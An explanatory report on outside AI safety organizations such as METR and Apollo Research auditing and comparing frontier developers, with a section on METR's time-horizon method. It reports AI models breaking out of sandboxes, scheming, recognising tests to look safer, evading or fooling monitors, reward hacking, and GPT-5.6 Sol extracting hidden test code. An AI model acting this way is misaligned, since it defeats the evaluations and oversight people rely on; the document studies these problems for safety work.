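# Outside AI safety organizations as comparers and auditors of frontier developers

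## Outside evaluators and the safety work developers do themselves

Outside safety organizations study or check the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) without belonging to a government or to a company that builds it. Many are small nonprofits. They watch the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR in September 2026 that the whole field of evaluation consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

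Developers' own safety teams now do much of the testing and research that small outside groups used to do. These teams have the models, the computing power and the money. The outside groups have therefore had to ask what work a developer would not do, or could not do credibly. Several have moved toward such work, including comparing companies, auditing their safety claims, tracking their promises and advising governments.

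### The organizations involved

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as "frontier" as long as its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Safety teams at companies that build such models test each new one for dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards. They also monitor the AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor or a browser) that their colleagues use.

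METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own and how far they can speed up AI research. The evaluations listed on METR's website run from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Developers cooperated in most of them, but METR tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement. Apollo Research has a narrower focus, looking for models that secretly work against the people who made them. Both groups have recently changed what they work on.

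Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let Transluce look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. METR, Apollo and the company Goodfire signed similar agreements to work inside OpenAI. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, focuses on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.

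Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, launched the think tank AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) in January 2026. Its founding principle, as Fortune put it in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), is that AI companies should not grade their own homework. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that it aims to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal".

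Other groups publish scorecards. The startup Gray Swan scores models from many companies on 17 indicators. The website *Model Cards*, from a group called Free Systems, presents what developers disclose about their safety testing as trading cards, so that readers can compare the disclosures.

Governments also test some models before release. The government testers mentioned most often are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

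### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment. The model could complete most of the tasks only by breaking out. Anthropic's staff counted how often it used passwords or files outside the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the rate as 3.1%, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

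An audit instead starts with a claim or a standard. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the organization's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. For frontier AI, they add that the auditor must come from outside the organization and have deep access to non-public information.

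Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what such an auditor would have to work on. In a risk report, a developer argues how large a given risk from its models is. Anthropic's case on misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

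A single test score can't settle claims like these. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is reassuring if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. But Anthropic also found that the model's outputs mention a suspected test more often than those of any earlier recent Claude model, and conceded that this makes real-world behavior harder to predict. An evaluator could just report the score, while an auditor would want to know why Anthropic concluded from it that the risk was "low", which results its staff left out, and whether the people who ran the test thought it was any good. The auditor might well run new evaluations as part of that work.

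Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI auditing, in their full sense of the term, did not exist as of December 2025. The closest example they found was METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, which they placed among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

Developers use the word "audit" more loosely. Anthropic based its statement that Claude Opus 5 was its most aligned model to date on an "automated behavioral audit", which is an evaluation Anthropic runs on its own models. hugobowne's *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary, describes one round of testing. Anthropic's staff wrote about 1,150 scenarios by hand. An investigator model used them to conduct 2,300 sessions with the model under test, playing the user and faking the results of tools. A second model then scored the behavior on about 30 dimensions. The method tests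 a wide range of behavior at low cost. However, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may only reflect a shared blind spot.

### What developers test in-house

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic's own staff judged that the model could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon but not a novel one. They also measured its hacking skills, its contribution to AI research, its answers on child safety and mental health, its political even-handedness, and its resistance to hidden instructions that an attacker plants in a web page or file. Another Anthropic system card describes an alignment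 assessment that combines the automated test with reports from pilot users, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, and a review of the training data.

Other developers do similar work. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how OpenAI tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable the monitors. Google DeepMind combines automated tests with red-teaming, in which specialists deliberately try to get past a model's safeguards.

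*Lab entry* is when a developer's own staff take up safety work that outside organizations had been doing. This seems to have happened with METR's specialty, the study of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the company's own judgment on that question first, then adds that METR's outside testing was consistent with it. METR still does this work, but its result now serves as a second opinion on Anthropic's.

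Developers have good technical reasons to do safety testing themselves. Insiders can test a model while it is still in training and change it if they find a problem. Outsiders usually get access late and only briefly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, disclosed that OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model but that it got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Some testers told reporters for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they share a single connection to the model with other testing groups and soon hit its usage limits. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, has argued that testing just before release is too late in any case, because a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training.

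### Four reasons why a developer leaves work undone

There seem to be four reasons why insiders would leave a piece of safety work undone, even if they have better access and more time than outsiders.

Answering some questions requires confidential information from several competitors. Suppose a government wants to know which company's monitoring would most quickly catch an AI agent sabotaging the company's code. Someone would have to see each company's logs, the tricks its monitors miss, and probably its unreleased models. Anthropic is unlikely to give those to Google, but an outside group that has signed a confidentiality agreement with each company can at least ask for them. Brundage and colleagues count direct comparison across developers among the main benefits of auditors who work with more than one.

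Rival developers can still compare their released models without an intermediary, so secrecy is an obstacle only for what they keep internal. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both published their findings. Anthropic reported no severe misalignment in any model from either company, but found concerning behavior in simulated settings from all of them.

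Other work loses most of its value when the company under examination does it. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates the company's own progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it believed that internal use of the model had not doubled the pace. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR had just estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. He also cited a point estimate of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which includes 2.

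The objection is not conclusive. METR's figure concerned a different internal model, though one that Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in capability. The day after the release, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models. Still, when the company decides whether it has met a threshold, outsiders cannot tell an honest close judgment from a convenient one. METR would do the same calculation, but people would have more reason to believe the result. Brundage and colleagues draw the same lesson from the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which they link to excessive self-certification. The argument applies only to conclusions that others must take on trust. If a developer finds a flaw in a safety method and publishes enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, no designated outside evaluator is needed to confirm the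 finding.

Some safety work could produce results that hurt whoever pays for it. Gray Swan measured how often models resort to reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying a TechCrunch story, gives a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google would have had little reason to pay to publish that comparison. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps control of the conclusions.

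It is unclear how much this reason explains, since developers do publish bad news about their own products. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. Outsiders have the problem too. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". METR takes no payment from developers for its risk assessments, but it accepts free use of their models and has acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

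Last, a company may pass over work because most of the benefit would go to others. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy such flaws on the open market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Whoever funded the test would pay the full cost, while every other developer and every government could use it. One frontier developer dismissed the concern and suggested that its model could look for exploits on the internet.

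This is probably the weakest of the four reasons. A hundred thousand dollars is not much to a frontier developer, and one that badly wanted a harder test could buy it and keep it private. Brundage and colleagues also point out that a company benefits from costly safety work if customers, insurers and government buyers learn to reward it. They worry more that only some companies will take part, leaving the careful ones to bear the cost and the public exposed to risks from the rest.

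Of the four conditions, only the need for rivals' secrets prevents a developer from doing the work. In the other cases, the developer could do it but has little incentive to, or nobody would trust the result much, though a new law or a large enough grant might change that. Some work may meet only one condition. The harder cybersecurity test, for example, requires no competitor's data and could be useful whoever built it. A review of Anthropic's risk report requires only Anthropic's secrets, but someone other than Anthropic has to write it. The comparison of monitoring systems across companies meets all four conditions.

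## How METR, Apollo Research and others changed their work

METR initially denied that it was an auditor. It had tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, and some people concluded that it was overseeing the companies behind them. METR replied that it had audited neither model, and described the tests as research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. Its nondisclosure agreements gave it no right to publish its findings, and nobody had formally agreed to consider them before a release. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

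METR's top priority at the time was the science of evaluation. It wanted to design tests that others could run, and named governments, other outside groups and developers' own teams as possible users. So when a developer adopts one of METR's methods, that meets part of METR's goal.

### METR's turn to whole companies

In its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November, METR announced a much larger aim of regularly assessing whether the frontier AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. METR would periodically assess each company "as an entity" and combine the results into a public report on the industry. The evidence would come from tests of the most advanced models, real-world effects, extrapolation and information requested from the companies.

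A company-level assessment of this kind can cover things that a review at release misses. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. The risk then depends on what the model can do inside the company and who is watching it.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR assessed whether that model, or models soon to follow it, posed a catastrophic risk of loss of control. METR considered the assessment a big step forward from measuring capabilities, and wrote that it "inspired us to scale risk assessment across the industry".

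METR also made the monitoring of AI agents one of its three main lines of work. In one experiment, a model had to solve a PhD-level problem in one science while convincing an automated monitor that it was working on another. Monitors that could read the model's written reasoning did very well, largely because the model nearly always wrote down its plan for evading them. This may not last. METR also found that a small model could learn to fool a monitor built on the much larger GPT-4o when trained directly against it.

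The first company-level results came out in May 2026 as the Frontier Risk Report, for which METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, argues that periodic assessment of a company looked "much more promising" for misalignment risks than the usual review of one model at its public release. METR said the broad analysis and deep access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

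METR began regularly reviewing developers' own arguments, without announcing an end to any of its other work. METR (2026), for example, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 claim by claim. In the autumn of 2025, METR ran capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, and assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. In June 2026 it published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also continued to build longer tasks for its best-known measurement, the length of task that a model can complete, and extended its study of how AI affects programmers' speed from 16 developers to about 40.

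Only benchmarks of how models tend to behave and staged demonstrations of misalignment clearly became less important as evidence. METR gave them little weight in its risk assessment and relied more on incidents from real use or from its own difficult tasks, including some that the companies had reported to it privately.

### Apollo Research before 2026

When Apollo launched in May 2023, it planned to test frontier models for deception and serve as an external auditor of the companies that built them. For the UK's AI Safety Summit that year, it showed that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive its user (Apollo Research, 2024).

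By the end of 2024, Apollo had evaluated OpenAI's o1 before release and had found that several frontier models were capable of scheming, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend while hiding their intentions or abilities. Most of Apollo's earlier tests were meant to support an argument that models could not scheme, and these results invalidated that argument. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) therefore set out two new kinds of test. Apollo would first test whether a scheming model could do real harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in another AI system. From about the second quarter of 2025, it would test whether a developer's safeguards could contain a model that was assumed to be scheming competently.

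Apollo still advised on individual releases, and recommended that Anthropic not deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic changed the model before release. Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* reports that the released version schemed half as often as the early one when testers gave it no goal and no nudge. Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been adequate or overly cautious, and promised more targeted recommendations in future.

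### The conversion to a company

On January 20, 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The main reason Apollo Research (2026) gave was growing market demand for its research and evaluations, which it argued a nonprofit would struggle to meet at scale. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

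The new company raised money from investors and set up a separate product team, which started with tools to observe and control AI coding agents. It bought the intellectual property it needed from the old nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuation firm. To protect the mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for directors independent of the company and its funders, who are allowed to put the mission first. The board had three seats at the time, so Daniel Kokotajlo was the only such director to take office. Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but it intended to spend the remaining funds on the same mission.

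The product, Watcher, monitors a coding agent in real time and blocks or redirects actions that the customer doesn't want. It also lets a security team review past runs and analyze failures. Apollo Research claims on its website that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a month for startups and multinational companies.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

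Four days after announcing the conversion, Apollo got access to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It received another version two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5 without a formal assessment from Apollo.

In the system card, Anthropic printed an explanation that Apollo had co-written and endorsed. Apollo had seen no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it might be in a test, which made that result weak evidence. Apollo thought it would need substantial, time-consuming further experiments to learn much. It therefore declined to give a formal assessment and asked readers not to count its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

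The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar problem but did report a result. In three working days, it found no cases of the model sabotaging safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of the institute's interactions, down from 11.0% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. When the institute asked it to judge a single interaction, however, it recognized an evaluation 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The model had apparently become better at spotting the institute's tests while mentioning them less. When the institute published its finding, it warned that this might have distorted the result.

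Test recognition alone doesn't explain Apollo's decision on Opus 4.6. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists an assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which Apollo reported results in September 2025 despite strong signs that the model recognized tests. It also lists one from 2026 of Meta's Muse Spark, which had the highest rate of such awareness Apollo had observed. With Opus 4.6, Apollo had an ambiguous early result and thought that better experiments would take too long. More time might have led to an assessment, though the better experiments might not have worked.

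### From testing models to examining their training

Apollo Research announced in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that evaluations were now its "second priority", behind a "science of scheming", the study of whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. It argued that evaluations of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. Researchers have to learn how behavior changes as developers train models on longer tasks, and whether training against bad behavior removes it or only teaches the model to hide it.

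Apollo had studied scheming since it started, and the new program gave that research more emphasis. Apollo still called its evaluation campaigns central to the program, because it needed to compare many models to tell a general pattern from one model's quirk. Its assessments include GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

Apollo Research then proposed a new kind of outside examination in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, published on July 5, 2026. Apollo argued that a model might show signs of scheming partway through training and lose them, or learn to conceal them, before the developer finished it. An evaluator who saw only the finished model would find nothing. Apollo wanted outsiders to test intermediate versions, inspect the training data, and review how the developer had responded to warning signs. That review matters because a developer who keeps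 training away alarming reasoning may end up with a model whose reasoning only looks better.

In the autumn, Apollo turned to embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, records or staff. It had just finished two pilots in which it attacked the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI use to stop coding agents from taking dangerous actions. Apollo wrote on its website that it was moving from such external attacks "to primarily focus on embedded evaluations", to get a more holistic view of monitoring systems. That statement was about its work on monitors, and Apollo still offers pre-release evaluations. But on September 29 it claimed more broadly that all meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. In November it agreed to place six people inside OpenAI for four months, as Mowshowitz recounts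 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### AVERI, Transluce and Redwood

AVERI launched in January 2026, so it had no earlier program to change. It promotes outside auditing, but Brundage wrote that "we're not trying to be the auditors exactly". AVERI planned a few pilot audits to show that outside auditing was feasible, but most of its work would go into standards, tools and policy.

AVERI's staff had helped write AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, which Brundage called a "bronze standard". He wanted a more demanding one that would specify, for example, when a company should show auditors its training process and whether auditors should work on company laptops. One of AVERI's tools, BenchRisk, scores the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could apply it to a developer's private tests and vouch for them without revealing their contents. AVERI also wanted insurers and corporate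 buyers to reward companies that undergo audits. It wanted a body to check the auditors, modeled on the one the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal.

There is less evidence that Redwood and Transluce changed their work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Redwood joined METR in documenting how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Transluce took on the review of OpenAI's alignment tests in November. Each is a new auditing assignment, but one assignment doesn't establish that either group changed its program.

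### Did developers' own testing cause the change?

The timing fits reasonably well with one possible explanation, that the outside groups retreated and looked for other work as developers took over the testing. By February 2026, Anthropic's automated audit covered sabotage, deception and self-preservation, which overlaps heavily with what Apollo tests. Anthropic had also released Petri, a public tool for running similar tests on any company's models. It used Petri to compare Opus 4.6 with competitors across 362 investigations per model, with models from three developers as the scorers. Opus 4.6 placed at or near the front on most safety measures. Apollo's list of assessments, which runs to July 2026, includes no Anthropic model after the one it declined to assess.

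That gap in the list could have several causes, and Anthropic wrote that it still wanted Apollo's help. Neither METR nor Apollo gave competition from developers as a reason for the changes described above. Apollo came closest in December 2024, when it wrote that most research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, followed directions that frontier companies were also pursuing. It said there should be an outside organization whose work was less correlated with theirs. But Apollo wanted to respond by doing more interpretability research, and was looking for a large funder to pay for it. In its May 2026 update, it described teams for scheming, monitoring and governance but none for interpretability, and did not explain why.

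Apollo's July proposal also contains a version of this argument. Apollo conceded that developers are much better placed than outsiders to find problems they have a strong incentive to find, such as a model cheating in a way that spoils its training. It saw a need for outsiders where the developer lacks the incentive or the credibility. Apollo could have made this case for dividing the work even if developers had never expanded their safety teams.

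Other evidence, however, suggests that METR and Apollo were willing to do work that developers also did. With Watcher, Apollo moved into monitoring coding agents, even though Anthropic and OpenAI already had their own systems for this. Both groups also kept testing individual models before release, which is the work developers were supposedly taking from them.

Better access explains METR's change more directly. METR needed to use companies' internal models to assess them, and it had complained of poor access since its first tests. But it announced the program before it had access to all four companies' models, so the access came partly from METR's own negotiating. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) still found access limited in many cases.

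Apollo attributes its conversion to market demand. A company raising money has a strong incentive to describe its market as growing, but there is some support from buyers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for the company's claims about capabilities and safeguards. Such demand is some evidence against the retreat theory, since developers who could do everything themselves would not need to ask for help. It is compatible with a milder version, in which developers do the routine testing and want outsiders for credibility.

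Models' ability to recognize tests probably influenced Apollo's research the most. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) put the rate of recognition at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for models in experimental training. It also reported that covert harmful behavior rose when researchers removed this awareness and fell when they introduced it, so a model that suspects a test can look safer than it is. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gave this as a reason evaluators need to see inside models. It is also a good reason to examine training, where evaluators can look at how a model came to behave well. METR's low opinion of behavior benchmarks may have the same source, though that is an inference.

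Funding seems to have affected how fast the groups could change more than what they changed to. METR had already designed its three programs when it asked donors to fund them in 2025, and in 2026 it thanked donors for making new hires possible. Apollo's leaders had complained in 2024 that fundraising took up much of their time. Investors would relieve that pressure, which probably played a part in Apollo's conversion to a company, though Apollo mentioned only the scale that a company could reach.

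New laws explain little of the change so far. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a critical essay, points out that Apollo's early plan assumed regulations requiring independent audits and action on worrying results, and objects that no such regulations exist. By July 2026, Apollo itself did not expect a legal requirement in time, and it designed its proposal to work through voluntary agreements. Apollo did, however, open a Washington office in June in response to what it described as significantly increased interest from the US government.

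The incidents of summer 2026 did not prompt these changes. METR had announced its company assessments in November 2025, and Apollo published its training proposal before the Hugging Face attack became public. Apollo later cited the attack to support its proposal, arguing that a test of the finished model could not have caught behavior that arose much earlier in development.

The larger effect was on the developers. In October, CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) described how evaluators went from a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry to high demand within two months. NPR also linked the expansion of outside evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI to the incidents. In July, Apollo thought access to training data would have to begin with small pilots on narrow slices or outdated runs. By November, according to ITPro, OpenAI had agreed to show Apollo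 training data, records of interventions and some unreleased models.

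## Comparing models and companies across developers

Cross-developer comparison means applying the same test or the same questions to several companies' models or practices. Anyone who pays for access to a released model can test it without the developer's permission, and developers have tested each other's models this way. Comparing what happens inside the companies is much harder, because each company has to give the outsider access and accept what the outsider publishes.

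Comparing the scores that developers publish is not enough, because scores with the same name often come from different tests. SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix bugs in real software, contains 500 tasks. OpenAI reported its results on 477 of them. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4. It averaged its scores over 5 attempts for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7. None of this is dishonest, and some of it probably comes from the rush before a release. Still, these choices alone could produce a gap of a point or two between two companies' scores.

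### Making two scores comparable

The models have to attempt the same tasks, preferably ones that none of them saw in training. They also need comparable software around them. A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to a program called a scaffold or harness, which gives it tools, carries out its commands and shows it the results.

Testers can use one scaffold for every model or pick the one that works best for each. A single scaffold is simpler to defend, but it can handicap a model whose developer trained it to work with different tools. Separate scaffolds come closer to how customers use the models, but testers must then put equal effort into each one, which is hard to prove. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes choosing a scaffold for each new model from several options, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products, Claude Code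 and Codex.

The computing budget matters because a model can often solve more when allowed to work longer. METR limits both time and tokens, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough.

Testers call the effort to draw out what a model can do "elicitation". A new model may fail at first for trivial reasons, such as an unfamiliar command format. METR therefore tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, adjusts the scaffold to remove such failures, and then runs the larger set that counts toward its score. If testers spent two weeks on one company's model and an afternoon on another's, the difference in scores would partly reflect the difference in effort.

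Testers also need a scoring rule, including a policy on cheating, and an error range that shows how much the score might change with a different sample of tasks. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of cheating policy changed the result by a factor of more than 20.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon, expresses a model's ability as a task length. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The model may finish them in minutes. The figure describes how hard the tasks are, but people often misread it as the time a model can work on its own.

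METR first needs to know how long the tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less of the background than someone who does similar work every day.

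The tasks come from three collections, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists as RE-Bench (machine learning research), HCAST (harder software engineering) and SWAA (short computer tasks). METR runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human expert needs for the task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%. With logarithms to base 2, the bracket is the number of times the task length would have to double to reach the horizon.

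Suppose a hypothetical model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A 1-hour task is two doublings below the horizon, so the formula gives a chance of success of $\sigma(0.6 \times 2) = \sigma(1.2)$, or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, and the chance falls to 23%.

The same curve gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times out of five. An 80% chance requires $\sigma(x) = 0.8$, so $x = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. Halving 4 hours 2.31 times leaves about 48 minutes.

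A second invented model might have the same 4-hour horizon but a slope of 1.2. It would succeed on 92% of 1-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 1 hour 48 minutes. The two models would tie on a chart of 50% horizons, although most people would much rather give a 1-hour task to the second one. METR partly addresses this problem by publishing both the 50% and the 80% horizon.

The 77% is also an average over many tasks of that length. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So two models with equal horizons could fail on quite different tasks, and a buyer couldn't tell from their horizons alone which suits a particular job.

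### Error ranges and the limits of the test

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes is well inside that range. The difference between the two models may still be more certain than either estimate, because both attempted largely the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise both estimates together. Ranking the models would require an error range for the difference.

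Long tasks make up a small part of the test. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. That narrowed the error ranges for the best models considerably. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, so the top of the scale depends heavily on estimates. The horizons of models tested on both collections changed, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs, so figures from the two versions shouldn't be compared directly.

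When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which requires tasks that the model often fails. If the model solves most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% beyond the data, and a few results can change the estimate substantially.

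Other researchers have run into the same limit. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Astra solved so much of the test that the researchers could give only a rough time horizon, between 8 minutes and an hour. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a horizon of 30 minutes on mathematics alone. It is encouraging that the two estimates agree, but neither is comparable with METR's horizons, for which models can reason in writing.

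METR's chart also has gaps. Once a model is public, METR publishes any estimate it considers reliable, but it doesn't have the staff to test every release. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon, and asked readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. A company may be missing from the top of the chart only because METR hasn't had time to test its models.

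### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with ReAct, one of its standard scaffolds. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

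METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle row, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

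A model that cheats hasn't done the task, and a customer who asked for working software would not accept the result, which favors METR's standard rule of counting these runs as failures. However, the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the rule can understate its ability. Leaving the runs out avoids judging them as failures or successes but discards evidence, and in this case it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the runs as successes is the hardest to defend as a measure of software skill, though finding and exploiting such bugs is also a skill, and one that matters for safety.

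Suppose a rival's model had a clean horizon of 20 hours. Sol would rank below it under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. Even under the standard rule, Sol's range of 5 to 40 hours would leave the order in doubt. METR believes the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so two testers using the same tasks and rule might still rank the models differently.

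Another weakness of the standard rule is that METR can only mark down the cheating it finds. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. A model that cheated more discreetly would get credit for some of the runs in which it cheated, and could rank above an equally capable model that cheated more obviously.

After its own measurement failed, METR still had to assess the risk. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This was probably the best evidence available, but some of it came from the company METR was evaluating.

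### GPT-6 Astra and the choice of harness

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar, game-like environments behave. People can solve all of these environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day the model was released in September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which doesn't favor any company's model, and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view as it works.

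The 37-point difference between the two scores comes from the software around the model. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", a claim that only the higher score supports.

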